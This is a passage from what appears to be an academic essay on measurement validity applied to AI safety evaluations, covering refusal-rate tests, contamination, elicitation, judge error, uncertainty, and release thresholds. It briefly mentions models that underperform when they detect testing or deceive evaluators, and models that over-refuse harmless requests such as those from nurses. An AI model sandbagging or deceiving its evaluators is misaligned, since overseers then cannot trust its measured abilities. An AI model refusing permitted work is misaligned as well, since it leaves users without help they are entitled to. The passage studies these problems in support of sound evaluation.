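Cizek allows one exception, illustrated by an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980. Men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line into cartons, and the experimenters judged their speed. When the line was very close to the packers, women did better because men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to move quickly. The higher failure rate among men revealed that arm length was affecting a score meant to measure packing speed.

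A follower of Messick can claim this as a case where consequences bear on validity. The test put one group at a disadvantage, and investigating why exposed construct-irrelevant variance. If nobody had looked at who was failing, the employer might have concluded that men were slow.

Cizek can claim it too. The fault was in the position of the assembly line, and it would have been there even if no employer had ever rejected anyone because of the test. The failure rate was only a clue to it. He adds that a narrower conclusion remained accurate, since women were faster, on average, under those conditions. An employer whose own line is equally close and can't be moved may need that information, in which case arm length is relevant to the job. An employer that wants to know who is quick in general could move the line back and see whether the difference disappears.

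The example supports consequential validity less than it first appears to, because the experimenters could see the unequal scores before anyone acted on them. Comparing the scores of relevant groups is an ordinary check on a measurement, and Cizek lists it among the evidence for what a score means. He also lists unequal effects on groups under whether a use is justified, so the same numbers can serve both purposes.

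A fault in a safety test could show up only after the model is released. Suppose the testers cut every response off after 200 words, and one model always gives 300 words of warnings before the harmful instructions. The classifier receives only the warnings and marks each response as a refusal. After release, some users who read the full responses cause harm. This harm is an effect of the model, but investigating it would reveal that the test had measured the length of the warnings. Borsboom could treat this discovery as evidence about what caused the score, while Cizek would count it as an instance of his exception.

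The exception is close to Messick's condition that harm counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Under both, the golf-ball result bears on validity, but the effects of a harsh but accurate test do not. The main difference is that Cizek regards such discoveries as rare and welcomes them when they occur, while Messick expected validators to look for them. Messick also wanted evidence that a test is relevant and useful for its purpose, which Cizek would move to the second question.

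### Replies from the other side

Shepard supports the argument from the public meaning of "validity" with a second court case, besides the employment case of 1971. In *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California issued an injunction in 1972 against using IQ tests to place Black pupils in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". The school district claimed that Black children who scored below 75 could not benefit from ordinary lessons and would be better off in the special classes. The judge noted that Black pupils were far more overrepresented in these classes in California than in states that used other criteria, such as achievement tests and teachers' evaluations. He also accepted that a wrong placement did irreparable harm, because the special classes taught grooming and social skills at the expense of academic ones. Shepard concludes that the test might have been a valid measure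 of intelligence elsewhere, but was not valid for this decision.

Cizek could split the district's claim in two. The first claim is that a child with a score of 74 can't benefit from ordinary lessons. This is about what the score means, and it may be false. The second is that the special class would be better for the child, which is about the effects of using the score. The case shows that a court may need evidence on both claims, but it doesn't show that they are the same question.

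Shepard's argument from test design is harder to answer. Shepard sees no reason to consider a test's purpose when designing it and then ignore that purpose when judging its validity. Testers decide what a test is for before they write it, and the purpose affects what counts as a good item. A mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof may be excellent in a Colorado classroom but would be unfair in an exam that compares pupils in Colorado and Florida. Purpose also affects how precise a test must be. A placement test needs most precision near its pass mark. Similarly, a refusal test used to decide releases at a 3% threshold has to distinguish 2% from 4%, while a coarser test could show that the industry's average had fallen from 40% to 10%.

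But the intended use of a test can determine what evidence is needed to establish what its scores mean, even if the effects of that use are not part of the evidence. A developer needs to know about the 3% rule to plan a sufficiently precise test, but it can check the precision without finding out whether the rule prevents any harm. So this argument shows that testers cannot validate scores without considering their use, but the effects of that use could still belong to a separate inquiry.

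The separation also depends on how the tester names the construct. Cizek asks whether American college admission tests measure "high school preparation for success in college", and treats their use in admissions as a separate question. Shepard replies that this construct already includes the outcome colleges care about. If high scorers still needed remedial writing courses, that would count against both the interpretation and the use. Likewise, if a developer calls its 2% "readiness for release", harm after release would count against the developer's interpretation of the score. If the developer says only that the model refuses most requests of a certain kind, interpretation and use are easier to separate.

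### How much of the dispute is about a word

In *The meaning of validity: consensus, what consensus?*, a 2012 presentation to assessment specialists, Newton and Shaw listed what most theorists accepted and then documented open dissent from it. Theorists disagreed about whether validity belongs to tests or to interpretations, and about the place of consequences. One textbook, on a single page, attributed validity to an assessment, to its results, and to their interpretations and uses. Shepard replied in 2016 that disagreement is compatible with progress, and that because the American testing standards contain an official definition, dissenters at least have to say where they depart from it.

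Often the disagreement makes no practical difference. Suppose the 2% is accurate but the 3% rule does more harm than good. Shepard would say that the test is not valid for deciding on releases, while Cizek would say that the score is valid but its use is unjustified. Both would tell the developer to change the rule rather than repair the classifier.

The choice of definition affects who has to gather evidence on consequences. Imagine that a contractor writes and validates the 1,000 requests, and a developer applies the 3% rule. Only the developer can see how people use the model after release. If validity includes consequences, the contractor can't call the test valid for release decisions without data it doesn't have. Newton and Shaw quote the testing specialist John Fremer's complaint that theorists have raised construct validation so high that it seems out of reach, and this requirement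 would raise it further. If validity excludes consequences, the contractor can finish its work and report honestly on what the scores mean. The danger is that the developer then cites the contractor's report and never justifies the rule. Shepard would expect more of test publishers, since they advertise their tests for particular purposes and promise benefits from them.

The other difference is whether bad effects can defeat a claim of validity. Borsboom says they can't, and Cizek says they can only if they reveal a fault in what the scores are supposed to mean. For Shepard, a claim of validity for a particular use also fails if the use doesn't bring the benefit that justified it. This could matter a great deal if a law allowed companies to release a model after "a valid evaluation". A company could comply under Cizek's definition, but not Shepard's, by using an accurate score with a release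 rule that it knew to be harmful. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring evidence for both the meaning of the score and the release rule, and naming who must supply each.

Cizek's separation is better for identifying what has gone wrong, because an inaccurate score and a harmful rule need different fixes. It gives adequate protection only if someone is responsible for deciding whether the score should be used.

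### Rankings and what benchmarks allow one to infer

Researchers in machine learning have reached a related position by asking what conclusions a benchmark score can support. Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) review the evidence for this in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Much of it comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare object-recognition programs. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Salaudeen and Hardt found a similar pattern with ImageNot, a deliberately different collection. Scores fell a long way, but the algorithms that had brought improvements on ImageNet brought similar improvements on ImageNot.

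The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why the ranking is easier to defend. They write a benchmark argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, must imply the inference I. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions. The simplest inference is from the average error on the test items to the expected error on new items from the same source. In the refusal example, each compliance counts as an error of 1 and each refusal as 0, so the average error is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. To expect about 2% on new requests, one has to assume that the model is independent of the test requests, that the test requests are independent draws from the same population as the new ones, and that there are enough of them.

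Inferring a broader ability, such as recognising objects in general, also requires that the benchmark represents the ability well and that results hold on other relevant benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores fail as estimates of general error rates, but that ImageNet rankings support claims of progress.

Rankings are less helpful for a safety decision with a pass mark. Suppose the limit is 3%, and three models comply with 1%, 2% and 4% of the original requests and with 5%, 10% and 20% of a new set. The order is the same, so a customer who wants the most resistant model can rely on it. But two models pass on the original requests, and none passes on the new ones. The order might also change if resistance to fraud and resistance to malicious software are separate attributes, since a new set could contain more of one kind of request than the other.

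Freiesleben and Zezulka consider consequences when someone wants to infer from a score that a model is ready for use. In their example, the machine-learning model GraphCast beat a leading conventional system on several measures in WeatherBench, a weather-forecasting benchmark. To conclude that a forecaster should adopt GraphCast, one must also assume that the scoring reflects how much right and wrong forecasts help or harm the people who rely on them, and that the benchmark task resembles the actual job. The usual scores often penalise missed storms too lightly, and GraphCast tends to produce blurred forecasts at longer range. A service that issues storm warnings would therefore need other evidence before adopting it.

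They call these assumptions conditions of "consequential validity", but apply them only to claims about deployment. A claim that GraphCast had the lower average error on the benchmark doesn't depend on them. Cizek could accept the same conditions under his second question, as part of the case for using the scores to choose a forecasting system.

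## What a sound evaluation procedure requires

Messick and Cizek would both want to know what the 2% means before a developer uses it to decide whether to release a model. To find out, the developer has to define the construct, choose requests that represent it, test the model properly and count the results correctly. An error in any of these steps can cause a model to pass or fail the 3% mark wrongly.

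Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often researchers take such steps. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new tests of language models, using keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522 candidates. Twenty-nine experts then kept 445 and answered the same questions about each. Their answers are approximate, since agreement averaged only 0.52 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time. The figures also describe academic benchmarks in general better than the tests behind release decisions, because only 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and the review misses tests that companies release without peer review.

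### Defining the construct and choosing the requests

A developer that never defines resistance to misuse can't tell which requests belong in a test of it. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmarks define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions cover concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness.

In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the concept being measured has several parts. Bean and colleagues advise testers to score each part separately, which would reveal a model that refuses to write insults but often helps with weapons.

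Once the developer has defined the construct, it can map it by listing, for example, ten kinds of harm, five languages and four styles of attack, which makes 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations, and writing five requests for each. The overall compliance rate would reflect all the combinations, but five requests are too few to judge any one of them. A model that complies with 45% of fraud requests in Swahili has about a 5% chance of refusing all five (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). If some combinations are especially dangerous, the developer needs more requests for those.

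Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks rely entirely on readily accessible data and another 27.0% rely on it in part. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers. A refusal test built from attacks already posted online has a similar bias, because developers have had time to block those attacks. It helps if testers disclose such gaps, but only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed (34%) specify which risks they leave out.

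How often each kind of request occurs also matters. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the compliance rate for each kind by its share of real queries. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model complied with 2.2% of self-harm requests, which make up 0.05% of queries, and with 15.2% of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93%. The second compliance rate is about seven times the first, but by the formula, the model would give a harmful answer about self-harm in roughly 1 of every 90,000 queries and a sexual one in 1 of every 110. (Their own table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Frequency is still a poor guide to harm, since one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of sexual ones.

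The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act provides a ready-made list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, relevant to systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Experts classified a sample of 597 questions, and the language model that agreed best with them classified the rest. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

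On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions related to hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% to unreliable performance, though a question could count under several headings. Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

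These zeros are less alarming than they look. The six benchmarks are mostly general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic use a SecureBio test, but they excluded it and the confidential tests that specialist contractors run. The hallucination figure is also inflated, because it includes ordinary exam questions on which a wrong answer may only reflect ignorance. The study gives good reason not to treat general benchmarks as evidence about the gravest risks, but it can't show that nobody tests for those risks.

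### Keeping the requests out of the training data

Suppose that 400 of the developer's 1,000 requests were in the model's training data, and the model learned to refuse all of them. The 20 requests it complied with were therefore all among the other 600, so its compliance rate on unfamiliar requests is 20 / 600 = 3.3%, and it should have failed the evaluation.

A leak like this can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text and testers often publish their requests online. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret and adding a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that lets people search training data for the test. Testers can also write new items of the same kind and compare scores on the old and new items. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on the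 new problems.

Another solution is for an outside body to hold the test. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) reported that NIST, the American standards agency, has begun a programme to test models on data they haven't had access to. It will start with models that handle images as well as text.

### Eliciting what the model can do

A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried to get a high one. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "elicitation" for the methods that bring out a model's full ability, such as carefully written prompts and access to external tools. A criminal might spend a month using a model to find a flaw in a program. If testers ask the model just once, in plain words and without giving it tools, it may fail even though it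 is capable of finding the flaw.

The number of attempts can make a large difference in a refusal test. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 1,000 requests when each is tried once. If it has a 2% chance of complying on every attempt at any request, an attacker who tries each request ten times will succeed at least once with about 18% of them (1 − 0.98^10). If it instead always complies with the same 20 requests and never with the other 980, the rate stays at 2% however often the attacker tries. One run of the test can't distinguish these two cases. Bean and colleagues cite tests by Phuong and others in which the highest scores came from answers that the models rarely gave. The models could do the tasks, although any single attempt would probably fail.

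Testers also have to choose which version of the model to test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that testing a model with its safeguards on can understate how dangerous it will be once someone bypasses them. A model may also show less than its full ability if it detects that it is being tested.

The effort an evaluation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. For example, a developer that says its model can't help a determined attacker has to test it with determined attackers.

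### Scoring the responses

Suppose an automated judge marked the 1,000 responses and flagged 20 as compliance. The judge catches 90% of true compliance but also wrongly flags 1% of refusals. If p is the true compliance rate, d is the share of compliance that the judge detects and f is the share of refusals that it wrongly flags, the observed rate should be about dp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives a corrected rate:

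p = (observed rate − f) / (d − f) = (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.011

The model actually complied with about 11 of the requests, or 1.1%. The judge caught ten of these and wrongly flagged about ten refusals, so it reported 2%. Even a low false-alarm rate has a large effect here because the model refused so many requests. Judges with different error rates could report the same 2% for models with very different true compliance rates.

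| Share of compliance detected | Share of refusals wrongly flagged | Corrected rate when the judge reports 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 4.0% |

To estimate the judge's errors, testers can have people mark some of the same responses. People disagree too, and the simple percentage of agreement is misleading when compliance is rare. Two graders who each pick 2% of the responses at random will agree on about 96.1% of them (0.98² + 0.02²), nearly always because both called a response a refusal. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, corrects for this:

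kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the graders agree on 98% of the responses, kappa is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.49. In this case, each grader marks 20 responses as compliance, but only 10 responses are marked by both.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, looked for statistics of this kind in 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found none in 26. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure and coded them alone, with three language models as a check, so the share may differ in the field as a whole. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system is deployed.

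Agreement between graders is no help if the scoring rule is wrong. Caban describes a benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, and any two graders who applied the rule correctly would have agreed on those passes. Safety tests are especially prone to passing idle agents, since an agent that does nothing also does no harm. To find agents that are both useful and safe, a tester has to check that they completed the tasks.

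### Stating the uncertainty

Even with perfect scoring, 20 compliances in 1,000 requests don't establish that the rate over all similar requests is exactly 2%. Another 1,000 requests might produce 14 or 27. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, and the method that produces it captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. If p is now the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96, its limits are

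[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, this gives an interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. That includes the 3% pass mark, so the developer can't rule out that the model should have failed. With 40 compliances in 2,000 requests, the interval would be about 1.5% to 2.7%, which is entirely below the pass mark.

The formula assumes that the results are independent. Suppose the developer wrote only 100 distinct requests and reworded each one ten times, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The developer then has 100 independent results instead of 1,000. If the model complies with two of the 100 requests, the interval is roughly 0.6% to 7.0%.

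The judge's errors add further uncertainty. If the developer knew that the judge detects 90% of compliance and wrongly flags 1% of refusals, it could correct both ends of the original interval and get about 0.3% to 2.3%, which would be a pass. But it has to estimate these error rates. If people check 200 refusals and find that the judge wrongly flagged two, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 0.3% to 3.6%. If the rate is 0.3%, the corrected compliance rate is 1.9%. If it is 3.6%, false alarms alone would usually produce more than 20 flags, so the developer can infer almost nothing about the model from the result. The developer could learn more by paying people to check another 2,000 refusals than by sending the model more requests.

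A model that refuses all 1,000 requests in a test could still have a failure rate above zero. The highest true rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, which is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives approximately the same limit. If the public sends the model 10 million similar requests, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful answers. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million requests without a failure.

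Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. In its report AI 800-3, NIST used a more advanced approach, analysing the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks with statistical models that account for differences between test items. These statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They estimate generalised accuracy, NIST's term for accuracy across the wider population of questions that a benchmark samples. A developer that wants to know about future misuse needs this kind of estimate, but the statistics can't correct a biased choice of requests.

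### Comparing the result with other tests

If the refusal test measures resistance to misuse, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of resistance. Their scores should correlate less with unrelated abilities, such as mathematics. Psychologists call these two expectations convergent and discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked them by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and correlated the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

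Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, generally ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection often disagreed, and many of the correlations between their rankings were close to zero or negative. A model's refusal ranking may therefore depend heavily on which refusal test the developer picks.

The researchers repeated the comparison with individual test items, asking whether a single underlying trait could predict a model's results on two benchmarks about as well as a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, roughly the chance that a prediction ranks a correct response above an incorrect one. Using separate traits raised AUC by 0.012 for pairs of benchmarks on the same capability and by 0.032 for pairs on the same safety concept. The largest increase, 0.062, came from pairing refusal benchmarks with over-refusal benchmarks,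 which measure whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Models that scored well on one kind tended to score badly on the other. This fits the suspicion that a low compliance rate partly reflects a general readiness to refuse, as with the model that turned away nurses.

How a benchmark is scored also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues compared how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers judged by a language model) predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between scoring by a language model and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. If a developer confirms its refusal test with a second test that uses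 the same kind of judge, the two may agree because of the judge.

Weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several dimensions and that the parts of a legitimate composite need not correlate, as with the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. Borsboom would call such a composite an index, and resistance to misuse may be one too.

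### Reporting and replicating the test

Outsiders can't check any of this unless the developer reports what it did. McCaslin and colleagues mention OpenAI's report on its o3 model. For that report, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in the benchmark ProtocolQA with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may have improved the test, but readers can't compare the result with other ProtocolQA scores unless they know exactly what changed.

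*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should also release the result for every item. An outsider who had all 1,000 responses might notice that the 20 compliances all involve weapons, or that the judge misread half of them. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. Such data could help researchers see when a test has stopped being useful. By 2023, the toxicity benchmark RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024.

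Publishing the test requests makes it harder to keep them out of training data, and published attacks can also help criminals. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in their report.

Small differences in procedure can make a result fail to replicate. Desai and colleagues compared some of their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.74. On four others it was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question and Desai and colleagues had not. The two studies had just three models in common, so these figures are rough. Still, a developer whose model passes with one style of prompt should check whether it passes with another.

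### What current standards ask for

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of models with systemic risk a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

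The Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods should minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and they must match the abilities of potential misusers and the way people are likely to use the model. For the refusal test, a single polite attempt per request would not be enough if a likely attacker would do more.

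Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when the model has already been shown to be comparably safe, and when the developer can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, for example to the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.

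The Code does cover an AI system's effects on people. Prandi and colleagues describe duties to monitor a model after release and to report serious incidents. These duties could reveal that a 2% score was misleading, but they are not designed to find out whether using the test itself did harm, for example by leading the developer to make its model refuse requests from nurses.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a NIST draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, describes voluntary practices. Its stated aims are validity, transparency and reproducibility, and a tester can meet all three without studying what happens after someone acts on a score. Similar guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers choosing, running and debugging a test.

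STREAM is a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a report should explain the threat that a test addresses and which results would indicate or exclude a dangerous capability. It should give an example item and describe the grading, the model version, its safeguards and the elicitation methods. It should also state how many times the testers ran the evaluation, how uncertain the results are, and either how people performed on the same task or why that comparison isn't feasible.

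STREAM goes further than many checklists on interpretation. It asks developers to report what evidence would disprove their conclusions, whether they registered this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements. If the refusal test had produced its 2% on the evening before the release, readers would learn that nobody had time to question it. But McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard judges only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or the interpretation of risk. The only effect of an evaluation they consider in detail is that publishing a report on it might help someone misuse a model.

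### When the procedure is sound but the construct is wrong

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, shows why following every step may not make an evaluation sound. Its questions describe ambiguous situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

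Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than they resemble rankings on other bias benchmarks. On average, the correlation with reasoning benchmarks was stronger by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers more commonly report accuracy.

The error is inferring that a model is free of bias from its accuracy on BBQ, and larger samples or better graders wouldn't fix it. The collection that Prandi and colleagues analysed includes 58,492 BBQ questions, which is enough for a very precise accuracy score. These make up 96.4% of the collection's questions about bias, so a map of its topics makes bias look thoroughly covered.

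A defender of the procedural view could reasonably reply that this inference is part of the procedure, and that researchers found the fault by comparing BBQ with other tests. But comparison exposes a fault only if somebody thinks of the right alternative test. Suppose a developer protects a model with a filter that blocks any message containing an alarming word, and all 1,000 test requests contain one. The requests are new, experts check every response, and an independent laboratory replicates the result. Other refusal tests give similar results because they use alarming words too. The model passes every test, but the filter can't stop a criminal who avoids those words. The first sign of trouble might be a crime committed with the model's help. Messick and Cizek would both accept that as evidence against the measurement.

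A completed checklist can hide this kind of mistake. Bean and colleagues turned their review into eight recommendations with a checklist, and they ask testers to explain any item they skip. Researchers had offered some evidence of validity for 53.4% of the benchmarks reviewed, but nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. A developer can likewise define its construct badly, report the definition in full and satisfy a reviewer who checks only that a definition exists. To find out whether the 2% reflects resistance to misuse, the reviewer would have to read the requests and consider what else could have made the model refuse them.

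## How the costs of error enter the pass mark

Even if a reviewer is satisfied that the 2% reflects resistance to misuse, the developer still has to decide whether 2% is low enough. Whether the pass mark should be 3%, 1% or 5% depends partly on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model compared with holding back a harmless one, so the 1,000 responses alone can't settle it.

### A rule for releasing a model

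Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, given all the evidence. Wrongly blocking a safe model has a cost B, which includes the help that its users never get. Wrongly releasing an unsafe one has a cost R. If the right decision costs nothing, releasing the model has an expected cost of pR and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Releasing is better when

pR < (1 − p)B, or p < B / (B + R)

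If releasing an unsafe model is 9 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the developer should release a model only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. A model that is 5% likely to be unsafe would pass under the 10% limit and fail under the 1% limit, on the same evidence.

This 5% is a value of p, the chance that the model is unsafe, and not a compliance rate. To get from a score to p, the developer has to know how often safe and unsafe models get such scores. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 similar models are unsafe, and that 90% of the safe models and 40% of the unsafe ones score below a pass mark of 3%. Then 810 safe models and 40 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 40 / 850 = 4.7% chance of being unsafe. With a pass mark of 1%, perhaps 60% of the safe models and 5% of the unsafe ones would pass. That would be 540 safe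 models and 5 unsafe ones, and the chance would fall to 0.9%, but the developer would hold back 360 safe models instead of 90. A real developer would have trouble estimating these shares, because it would need to know which earlier models turned out to be unsafe.

Developers also have options between releasing and blocking, such as releasing a model with filters. Let B be 1 and R be 99. For the model with a 5% chance of being unsafe, releasing costs 4.95 on average and blocking costs 0.95. If filters would prevent 90% of the harm and cost 0.2 in lost usefulness, releasing the model with filters costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 9.9 ≈ 0.7, which is less than either. AI companies mostly use pass marks to decide when to add safeguards like these. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability levels that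 trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

The developer could also test further. A perfect test would prevent both mistakes, so it would be worth up to 0.95 to this developer. If R were 9, releasing the model would lead to an average loss of only 0.45, and the test would be worth at most that much. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes. Testers could begin with a less burdensome test, such as multiple-choice questions, if failing it is enough to rule out elevated risk from a model.

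### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face the same problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought this depended on how serious a mistake would be. He would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. If Rudner is right, the developer makes a value judgement as soon as it writes "this model resists misuse", even if someone else decides whether to release the model.

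Freiesleben and Zezulka find inductive risk even in benchmark results that nobody uses directly for a decision. Their example is a competition to predict how the lives of children in a long-running study would turn out. The low scores suggest that such outcomes are hard to predict. If this conclusion is wrong, policies may be less effective and consistent than they could have been. If researchers had wrongly concluded that the outcomes were easy to predict, governments might spend money on algorithms that fail the people they should help.

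Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who must act. Jeffrey pointed out that the same finding can inform several decisions. Live polio virus would be worse in a batch of vaccine for children than in one for animals, so no single standard of proof suits both uses. An AI evaluator could likewise report that a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and a hospital might then reject the model while a video game studio accepts it.

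Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was sufficient. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a scientist can be 5% confident in something without also deciding to accept a hypothesis about that confidence.

Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in 2000, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists in these studies had to classify doubtful growths on slides of rat livers. A pathologist who calls the doubtful ones malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous. These judgements come before anyone calculates a probability, so a scientist can't avoid them by reporting a probability.

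Safety testers make similar judgements when they choose a judge to score responses. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses automated judges designed to minimise the "false-safe rate", how often a judge marks a harmful response as harmless. Suppose a model complies with 11 of 1,000 harmful requests. A cautious judge that catches 98% of compliance and wrongly flags 3% of refusals would report about 40 compliances, or 4%. A lenient judge that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5% would report about 14, or 1.4%, so the model would meet the 3% pass mark only with the lenient judge.

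Jeffrey's defenders can answer that testers who know both judges' error rates can correct the two scores and get about 1.1% from each. But no formula can correct for requests that nobody wrote or attacks that nobody tried. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, treats the ability that evaluators elicit from a model as a lower bound on what people might later get from it. How much evaluators should add for undiscovered methods depends partly on how bad it would be to add too little.

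The stakes can also affect how much testing is needed. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) discusses the view that a doctor may need more tests, or more reliable ones, to conclude that a patient has a 75% chance of terminal cancer than to conclude that the patient has a 75% chance of flu. The paper distinguishes this view from inductive risk, but in both cases the evidence needed depends on more than the probability.

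However, people who allow for the cost of error at every step may count it several times. Suppose the best estimate of a model's chance of being unsafe is 2%. The people who write the requests, run the attacks and score the responses each double the estimate to be careful, so the committee sees 16% and blocks the model because the limit is 10%. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

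Jeffrey's advice is therefore still useful, even if evaluators can't follow it completely. They can publish the judge's error rates and show how the result changes under other reasonable choices, so that the committee can allow for the consequences of errors without counting them twice. A single grade makes this harder. *AILuminate* has a top-level grade to help non-technical users decide, for example, whether to release or buy a system, and its developers calibrate the grades against the best systems now available. A good grade may then mean that a system is no worse than its competitors, and they may all be too dangerous for the buyer's purpose.

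Philosophers have moved towards Rudner's side. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that the view of science as value-free seems to have lost support since 2000, though it leaves open whether the debate is over. According to the paper, value judgements are inescapable when scientific uncertainty makes it hard to compare the effects of different policies.

### How educational testers defend a pass mark

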